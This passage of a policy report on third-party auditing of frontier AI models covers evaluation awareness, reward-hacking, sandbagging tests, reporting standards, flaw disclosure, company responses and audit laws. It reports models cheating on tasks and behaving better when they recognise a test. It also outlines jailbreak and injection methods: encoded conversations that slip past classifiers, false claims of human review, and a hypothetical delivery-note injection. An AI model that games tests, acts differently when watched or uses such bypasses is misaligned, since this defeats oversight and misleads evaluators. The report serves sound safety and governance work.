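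The cheating is also a finding about how the model behaves. A company that plans to let Sol work unsupervised may care more about that than about the time horizon.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that were much longer or more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such a task is harder to cheat on because software can't easily score it. But the result depends on the judgement of a few people, so a reader needs to know who they were and how often they agreed.

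### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test. It led the model to believe that a high score could cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that 52% of the model's samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it thought it was taking an alignment test, and that some samples named the type of test.

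When Apollo gave the model no reason to do badly, the figure was 0%. The incentive itself seems to have revealed to the model that it was being tested. The auditor can still report that the model didn't underperform in this test, but can't infer that it would be equally honest when it believed the consequences were real. A more convincing test would hide the incentive in material that looked like ordinary work.

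By the end of 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). METR had warned in its evaluation of Sol that a large drop in misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the sentence made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a couple of days and used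 a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, an obvious test could understate cheating by a factor of almost five.

Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they have recognised a test. Reviewers found that this recognition had influenced something the model did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. That omission matters more than the 43% figure because, if the model behaved better when it recognised the test, the results are too reassuring by an unknown amount. An auditor could estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests, as peralice did.

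In Transluce's August 2026 study of how models adapt to the person asking, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues asked Claude models the same questions under 280 user identities, given through details such as an email address and a short note about the person's job. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would when the user was a famous person in AI rather than an ordinary member of the public. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious.

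The effect extended beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment, the models mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials.

These shifts are too small to overturn most audit results, and Zhong and colleagues didn't find them obviously harmful. But they could matter when a result is close to a limit. An auditor who logs in with a well-known name or an AI company's email address should record that, and should repeat part of the test from ordinary accounts.

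### System cards and the STREAM standard

Developers usually publish their test results in system cards, which have no fixed format. Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the cards rarely explained how the results led to the conclusions. For example, OpenAI concluded that o3 didn't have dangerous biological capabilities after the model matched or beat human experts on three of the four published tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting and scored near the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores were compatible with its conclusion or what scores would have changed it.

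Missing details about the method can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting only one attempt at each task. When it allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

A report can be unclear even about which model version a finding covers. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the section on self-improvement opens with the conclusion that "GPT-5.4 Thinking" did not meet the threshold for high capability, and then presents results for GPT-5.5. The sentence that states the finding names the wrong model, probably because OpenAI copied it from an earlier card.

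McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for filling such gaps. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and the researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the evaluators built and graded it
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities
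- how the model performed, with a measure of uncertainty
- how people or another suitable comparison performed
- how the developer interpreted the results, including what evidence would have changed its conclusion

A report can meet all of these criteria and still describe a bad test, because STREAM grades only the reporting. But a reader with this information is much more likely to notice that the test was bad.

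Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, 23 were left to compare. Sixteen of these were met at least partly by at least one report, but only eight were met in full by any. None of the reports met the other seven: they gave no example questions, no full account of how the evaluators had drawn out the models' abilities, and no concrete result that would have proved the conclusion wrong.

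| Report | Criteria met at least partly, for one benchmark |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form questions about biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

Missing details can affect how a reader judges a result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show the difference between the models.

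Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered a harder version of one test. Still, readers who learn that a model is as good as an expert could make very different decisions about safeguards than if they learn only that it is somewhat better than the last model.

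Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they were applying. To limit their own bias, they had two people grade most of the benchmarks separately and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose companies that already published more than most, and reporting seemed to them to be getting more detailed. The results are weak evidence about reports from late 2026, which would have to be graded separately.

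### Findings from outsiders

An outsider who discovers a flaw can fill in only part of a finding record. Suppose a customer discovers the trick with delivery notes that makes the shop's chatbot hand out discount codes. The customer can describe what happened and how to repeat it, but can't tell which version of the chatbot was running, why the trick worked or who should fix it. If the customer also reported the exact time of each conversation, the shop could look up the version and the full log.

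The customer also has to decide whom to tell, and when. In computer security, people who find a flaw commonly report it privately, agree on a date by which the company should have fixed it, and publish after that. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the company time to act without letting it keep the flaw secret forever. It works less well for AI, because the shop could block the trick with delivery notes, but the underlying weakness is in a language model that many other businesses use. The model's supplier needs the report as well, and may not be able to fix the weakness completely by any date.

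The public can still learn about a flaw that evaluators report privately. For example, when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, it found a single attack that produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The attack took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI published these facts in the system card and said it had since updated the safeguards several times, but it did not publish the attack itself.

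A reader can judge how serious the flaw was without being able to exploit it. The reader also learns that the finding was still open. A configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

### What to leave out

The details that make a finding easy to check can also make it easy to abuse. If the auditor published the steps for extracting addresses from the shop's chatbot, strangers could follow them until the database team fixed the flaw. The auditor can give the shop the full record immediately and publish it once the fix is in place. Waiting doesn't help if the detail is a working step towards a biological weapon, because the detail will remain just as dangerous.

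For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the detail out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Often less secrecy is enough. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the name of a pathogen from an example question and publishing the rest. For a private test, they suggest publishing only one question to keep the others out of training data.

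Commercial secrets are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before it appeared in November 2026, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Newsroom America reports one result as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company.

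METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In the four-company report published in May, some material had been removed without any indication in the text. Readers of the new report can see where material is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

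A redaction statement can be brief. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR. They state that Anthropic could have removed any passage or stopped publication but removed nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They also say they saw only the company's internal version of the report. Readers therefore know that Anthropic didn't censor the review and that the reviewers had little to check the company's account against.

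OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of Sol, on the informal understanding that they were checking only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But it noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

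When Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, he said Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Findings that embarrass a company often contain proprietary information, so people could still dispute what Amodei's rule allows a company to remove. The auditor could help settle such disputes by publicly judging the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report.

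Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors write two versions of the report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. This would at least ensure that the people who can order a fix have seen all the evidence.

### When a finding expires

Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next, even if the name stays the same. UK AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. If a report on the older checkpoint had concluded that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" without identifying the checkpoint, its conclusion would have been false for the newer one.

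A report should therefore state when its findings stop being valid. The shop's auditor might write that the conclusion about the 0.5% limit lapses after three months, or sooner if the shop changes the language model, the instructions, the filter or the connection to the database. The time limit is needed because what customers ask can change even if the system doesn't.

Some parts of a report go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would cover faster changes. Each night, the shop could run software that repeats the auditor's 20 requests for a stranger's address and alerts the database team if one succeeds.

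These conditions work only if someone notices when they are met. The shop rents its language model, and the supplier could update it without telling anyone. Unless the contract requires notice of updates, the shop might keep advertising an expired result.

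## Do companies act on what auditors find?

Auditors can report a flaw, along with a deadline and the person responsible for fixing it, without anything changing. Someone at the company still has to decide how urgent the problem is, fix it or accept the risk, test the result and close the case. Outsiders seldom see this process, so they have to rely largely on what companies publish to judge whether audits make models safer.

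### From a finding to a closed case

The work starts with triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and sending each to the people who can deal with it. At the online shop, the report of the leaked address goes to the database team immediately, while a report of a wrong delivery date can wait.

Auditors can initially underestimate how urgent a flaw is. In July 2025, testers at CAISI, the US government's AI institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws but at first thought other protections would keep attackers from using them. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate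 the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It might have given them low priority if CAISI had reported only its first impression.

Triage is harder when a flaw affects several companies. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that researchers often report a flaw to one developer but not to others with the same weakness. They call for a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. Such a centre could report the delivery-note trick to the supplier of the shop's language model and to other businesses that rent it.

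Each finding then needs one owner with the authority to change the part that failed. A customer service manager can't repair a database.

The owner may decide that a fix would cost more than the harm it prevents. For example, the shop might tolerate a chatbot that occasionally gives a delivery date one day too early. That can be sensible, but the shop should record who made the decision, why, and when someone will review it. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether the shop accepted the risk or forgot about it. Someone other than the owner should approve the decision, since the owner has a reason to avoid the work.

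If the owner fixes the flaw, the auditor, or at least someone who didn't write the fix, retests it and closes the case. With language models, a case may not stay closed. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

The file should therefore list the events that would reopen the case. AISI's suggested reasons for retesting a released system would also work here. They include a major model update, a new tool such as web search, extra training for a particular field, and the discovery of a new way around safeguards.

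### Why the original prompt isn't enough

The shop's auditor obtained the stranger's address in 14 of 20 attempts. Suppose the engineers change the chatbot's instructions and the next 20 attempts all fail. If the attack still worked 10% of the time, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row. More attempts would give a more reliable estimate, but even repeating one request 300 times would reveal little about how the chatbot responds to a differently worded request.

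If the shop blocks any delivery note containing the words "discount code", the original attack will fail every time. But an attacker could write "voucher", switch to French, or split the instruction between two notes, because the chatbot would still obey text written by customers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both narrow and broad repairs to its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and replies. Government testers found that they could get harmful material past the filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of forbidden requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filters didn't recognise it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the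 whole class of weakness.

The testers later built software that started with a fairly weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. An attacker could do the same, so an attack that succeeds only partly in a retest still needs investigating.

Anthropic also reports that its improved filters recognise disguised requests however they are encoded. A proper test of that claim needs encodings the engineers have never seen. An auditor could write 40 variants of an attack, give the engineers 20 and keep the rest for the retest. If the new filter stops all 20 variants the engineers saw but only eight of the others, it has learned the examples but not what they have in common. AISI takes a similar precaution when it measures what a model can do, using one set of tasks to find the best way to prompt the model and a different set to score it.

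The retest also needs to include harmless requests. A customer who writes "leave the parcel with my neighbour" should still get the parcel delivered there. If the shop made its chatbot ignore every delivery note, it would stop the attack but annoy many customers.

### What the Belfer study counted

Stephen Casper, the first author of the paper on black-box audits, and three co-authors have tried to measure how often companies respond to outside findings. Harvard's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026.

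The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. For closer study, they kept the 211 findings (19%) that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

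Using the developers' own frameworks makes the results harder for them to dismiss, because they had named these dangers themselves. But the frameworks focus on extreme risks such as weapons and sabotage, so the 211 probably leave out many findings about everyday harms such as biased answers.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

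They also checked whether policymakers had taken up any of the 211 findings. They documented this for 40 (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

The examples in the table are invented to illustrate the categories.

| Category | Findings | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 | A model writes better code than its predecessor |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | A jailbreak makes a named model help with a cyberattack |
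| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | The jailbreak reliably unlocks help with serious attacks |
| Of the 179, qualifying company response | 25 | The company announces a filter against the jailbreak and credits the evaluators |
| Of the 179, no qualifying company response | 154 | The next system card mentions "improved safeguards" but not the jailbreak |
| Of the 211, taken up in policy | 40 | A government report recommends tests for this kind of jailbreak |
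| Of the 40, binding action | 1 | A regulator orders the company to restrict access |

In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether a company acted on a finding. OpenAI publicly acknowledged AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 and mentioned several updates to the safeguards, but people could disagree about whether that response is specific enough. Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to criticism in METR's review, but improving the report's argument doesn't by itself make a model safer.

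### How much could the count miss?

The study concludes that there is limited *public* evidence of companies consistently responding to outside findings, but this does not prove that companies ignored 86% of them.

A company might fix a flaw without announcing it. Sometimes it has a good reason, for instance if the same attack still works on other companies' models. It might also want to avoid embarrassment, or include the fix in a general update without recording which report prompted it. The study can't determine how many of the 154 findings without a known fix were silently fixed. Companies would have dealt with 14% of the 179 findings if they had silently fixed none of the 154, and 57% (102 findings) if they had silently fixed half.

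Some findings may not have needed a response, perhaps because the model had already been withdrawn or another safeguard made the attack harmless in practice. This objection makes less difference to the result. If 50 of the 154 findings without a qualifying response had needed no action, 104 of the 129 findings left in the full set (81%) would still have no qualifying response. Even if 100 had needed none, the share would be 68%. The significant-risk criteria should also have removed many of the less important findings.

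Companies had little time to respond to the newest reports before the study appeared in November. A company criticised in August 2026 had less than four months to act and publish an account of what it had done.

Relying on published reports could bias the result in either direction. Testers often tell a company about a flaw privately, and if the company fixes it quickly, the flaw may never appear in a report. Leaving out such cases makes companies look less responsive than they are. But a company with the right to approve a report might also keep an unfixed flaw out of it, which would make companies look more responsive.

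The requirement for attribution matters because developers replace their models so often that a failure can disappear by accident. Customers benefit from the fix either way, but unless the company links it to the finding, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation made any difference, which is the question in the study's title.

Companies could record their responses to auditors' findings in system cards, but the cards' coverage of outside evaluations is limited. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

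### Fixes prompted by government testers

The best-documented fixes come from government institutes that worked directly with a company's engineers. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three months before GPT-5. It tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations and have individual safeguards switched off. OpenAI also disabled the system that would normally ban AISI's accounts.

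AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. One set of flaws let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to prevent this.

According to OpenAI, AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of this period. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker who set off that many warnings would probably lose their account before finding a jailbreak.

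OpenAI improved its monitoring using a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and tested it on the same set. A safeguard will usually do well against attacks that engineers used to improve it, so AISI's later attempts to find new jailbreaks are better evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flaws it fixed before each launch, or whether it left any unfixed.

Anthropic gave both government institutes early versions of its classifiers, and the institutes tested several versions with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models. The tests showed that the classifiers were vulnerable to false claims of human review and to encoded conversations, among other weaknesses. Anthropic says the testers found flaws both before and after release, but it doesn't date each one, so some of the repairs may have come after customers were using the models. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when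 CAISI found the two flaws in it.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025, and both had reason to choose successful examples. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both confirm the collaboration but refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. Their confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies invented the fixes, but it doesn't show how well each fix worked.

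These successes are consistent with the Belfer study. The institutes had deep access and frequent contact with engineers who could make changes, while an academic may publish a paper that nobody at the company has to answer. The flaws were also relatively easy to act on, because a company can block a jailbreak and still release its model on time. If an auditor concludes that no available safeguard makes a model safe enough to release, the company has to give up revenue or let a competitor get ahead. Neither company's account mentions delaying a release, so the cases are weak evidence about how a company would respond to such a finding.

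Collaboration also doesn't guarantee a retest. In April 2026, AISI couldn't check whether OpenAI had fixed the universal jailbreak that AISI had found in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own campaigns with external red-teamers reportedly confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. He accepts that the new safeguards may be strong and that monitoring adds protection, but criticizes OpenAI for deciding for itself whether the fix was good enough.

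### Not fixed, or fixed but not disclosed?

Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty in the Belfer study by keeping a public list of outside findings and what became of them. Each entry would include a reference number, the date the company received the report, the current status and the date of the last change. It would also list the version containing any fix and who retested it. The table shows what a reader could learn from different entries.

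| Public entry | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| No entry | The company may have fixed the flaw, rejected the report or never read it |
| Received, under investigation | The company knows about the report and has not yet announced a fix |
| Disputed, with reasons | The company doesn't think the finding is correct |
| Risk accepted, with reasons and a review date | The company has decided not to fix the flaw for now |
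| Fixed in a named version, company's own retest | The company made a change and believes that it works |
| Fixed in a named version, outside retest with new variants | Someone with less reason to be lenient has checked the change |

An entry needn't explain how to carry out the attack. For dangerous findings, a government institute could check the entry against the full record. This would also let companies disclose a fix without admitting in detail how bad the flaw was.

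Evaluators can sometimes check whether a company has fixed a flaw without the company's help. Someone who discovered a jailbreak in a public model could try it, along with several variants, on each new version. If the attack still worked, the company hadn't fixed it. If every variant failed, something had changed, although the evaluator couldn't tell whether the report had prompted the change. A future version of the Belfer study could retest a sample of the 154 findings this way. It would have to leave out models that are no longer available and flaws that outsiders can't test, such as weak monitoring inside a company.

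### Following up when the product keeps changing

Older industries require follow-up rather than relying on a company's goodwill. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that aircraft manufacturers can't approve their own designs. An independent authority certifies each type of aircraft, and airworthiness checks continue for as long as it is in service. Drug-safety monitoring continues after approval because trials miss some harms that take years to appear or that affect people unlike those in the trial. Financial auditors have to be independent because managers have reasons to make their company's accounts look better than they are.

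Aviation law also requires people to report safety incidents, and organisations exchange these reports so that one airline can learn from another's near miss. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) proposes using simulations to test similar rules for AI, but warns that the comparison is imperfect. A model's abilities change quickly, which makes an audit before release a "moving target". Experts also disagree more about what to measure in a model than about whether a patient has recovered or an aircraft is fit to fly.

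The Belfer Center study compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal procedures for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies act more consistently. Some of these procedures would work better than others for a model that changes every week.

| Practice elsewhere | Would it work for a model that changes weekly? |
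|---|---|
| Reporting incidents (aviation) | Yes, because a report remains useful after the company replaces the model |
| Sharing reports between companies (aviation) | Yes, if the recipients can keep working attacks secret |
| Monitoring for harm after approval (medicines) | Yes, if each report records the exact version, since the harm may come from one that is no longer in use |
| Repeated independent audits (finance) | Partly. They suit management and record-keeping, but a yearly audit would miss most versions of the model |
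| Certifying a fixed design (aviation) | Poorly. The certificate would describe last week's model |

A duty to fix a flaw should therefore cover every version of the model in which the flaw appears. If an auditor reports the delivery-note trick on Monday and the shop's supplier releases a new model on Thursday, the shop shouldn't be able to close the case just because the tested version no longer exists. It should have to show that the trick and its variants fail on the version customers now use. Nightly automated checks could then include these attacks, and the shop would reopen the case if any succeeded. A person would still need to add new variants from time to time, because a model can learn to pass a test that never changes.

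This would catch old failures that return, but an update could introduce new failures that no stored test covers. The continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues recommend could help detect these. For example, the shop's auditor could notice an unexpected rise in the number of discount codes and investigate before anyone had identified the trick behind it.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that all of these comparisons fit AI imperfectly. The older procedures deal with slower-moving technologies, mostly within one country, and with risks that people can describe in advance and harm they can usually undo. An AI system might also learn what an inspection covers and plan around it, which an aircraft can't do.

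The difference from aviation is greatest for open-weight models. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty type until engineers have fixed the fault. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can correct the next version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The audit, the fix and the retest therefore all have to come before release.

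## Who requires audits, and who appoints, pays and checks the auditors?

Most AI developers still decide for themselves whether to have an audit. Illinois has passed the first US state law that will require annual audits of the largest developers, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). According to the local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments answered concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

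A developer qualifies if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The online shop would not qualify, but the supplier of its language model might.

The act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The act does not cover a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses, for example.

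The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act. This section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. (In Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, lawyers at the firm Skadden describe an audit of all the act's obligations, but the official text is narrower and leaves out incident reporting and the protection of whistleblowers.)

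The developer sets the capability thresholds in its own framework, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. But Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A diligent auditor could therefore ask what evidence supports a claim such as "the risk is very low", though one who read the duty narrowly could just confirm that the company had published the right documents.

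Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer advice could audit it. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. No state body approves the auditor, and a developer may hire the same one every year or replace one it finds too critical.

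The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff, which Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, considers the most important kind of access.

The auditor's report must cover:

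- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for improvement
- how well the developer's internal controls work, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- what methods the auditor used and what kinds of information the auditor saw
- who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them

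The lead auditor has to sign it.

### What the state of Illinois can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

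The two state offices can also ask for access to the report, but again only with redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy. The act does exempt unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

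The European Union handled this differently in its Digital Services Act of 2022. The Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. A platform can remove confidential information from the public report, but must send regulators the complete version and explain the removals. The Act also bars an auditor who sold the platform related services in the previous year, or who has audited it for more than ten years in a row. Illinois could have copied both provisions without making any more secrets public.

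The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A first fine could be less than the cost of a thorough audit, which Brundage and colleagues thought might be $1 million or more. The fine would also be at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer the act covers. Bad publicity and the larger fines may be a stronger deterrent.

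### The other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

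California instead requires a large developer to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. California also normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Two further California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes both as enacted that year. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety practices. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors and bans anyone not listed from offering or conducting AI audits. According to the coalition,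 neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor. The coalition favours third-party audits and testified at hearings on both measures.

Virginia has so far ordered only a study of licensing auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. DLA Piper, citing SB 384, says the task is only to evaluate whether such a system would be feasible and what effects it would have.

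Two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act". It would have the federal government license and supervise verification organisations, which the largest developers would hire. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own, provided those rules also require independent audits.

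### Adversarial testing in the EU

The EU has made red-teaming a legal duty for some developers. Article 55 of its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce the risks. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

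This duty began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who breach it. The act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing, so a developer could rely entirely on its own red team.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise more, and get a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside their own staff, with two exceptions. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

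The second exception is realistic because few people can do the work, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators reduces outside testing just when more companies need it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission uses these evaluations mainly when it suspects a problem or lacks information, so they don't replace routine audits.

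### Auditors by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (Later government statements name SpaceX in place of xAI.)

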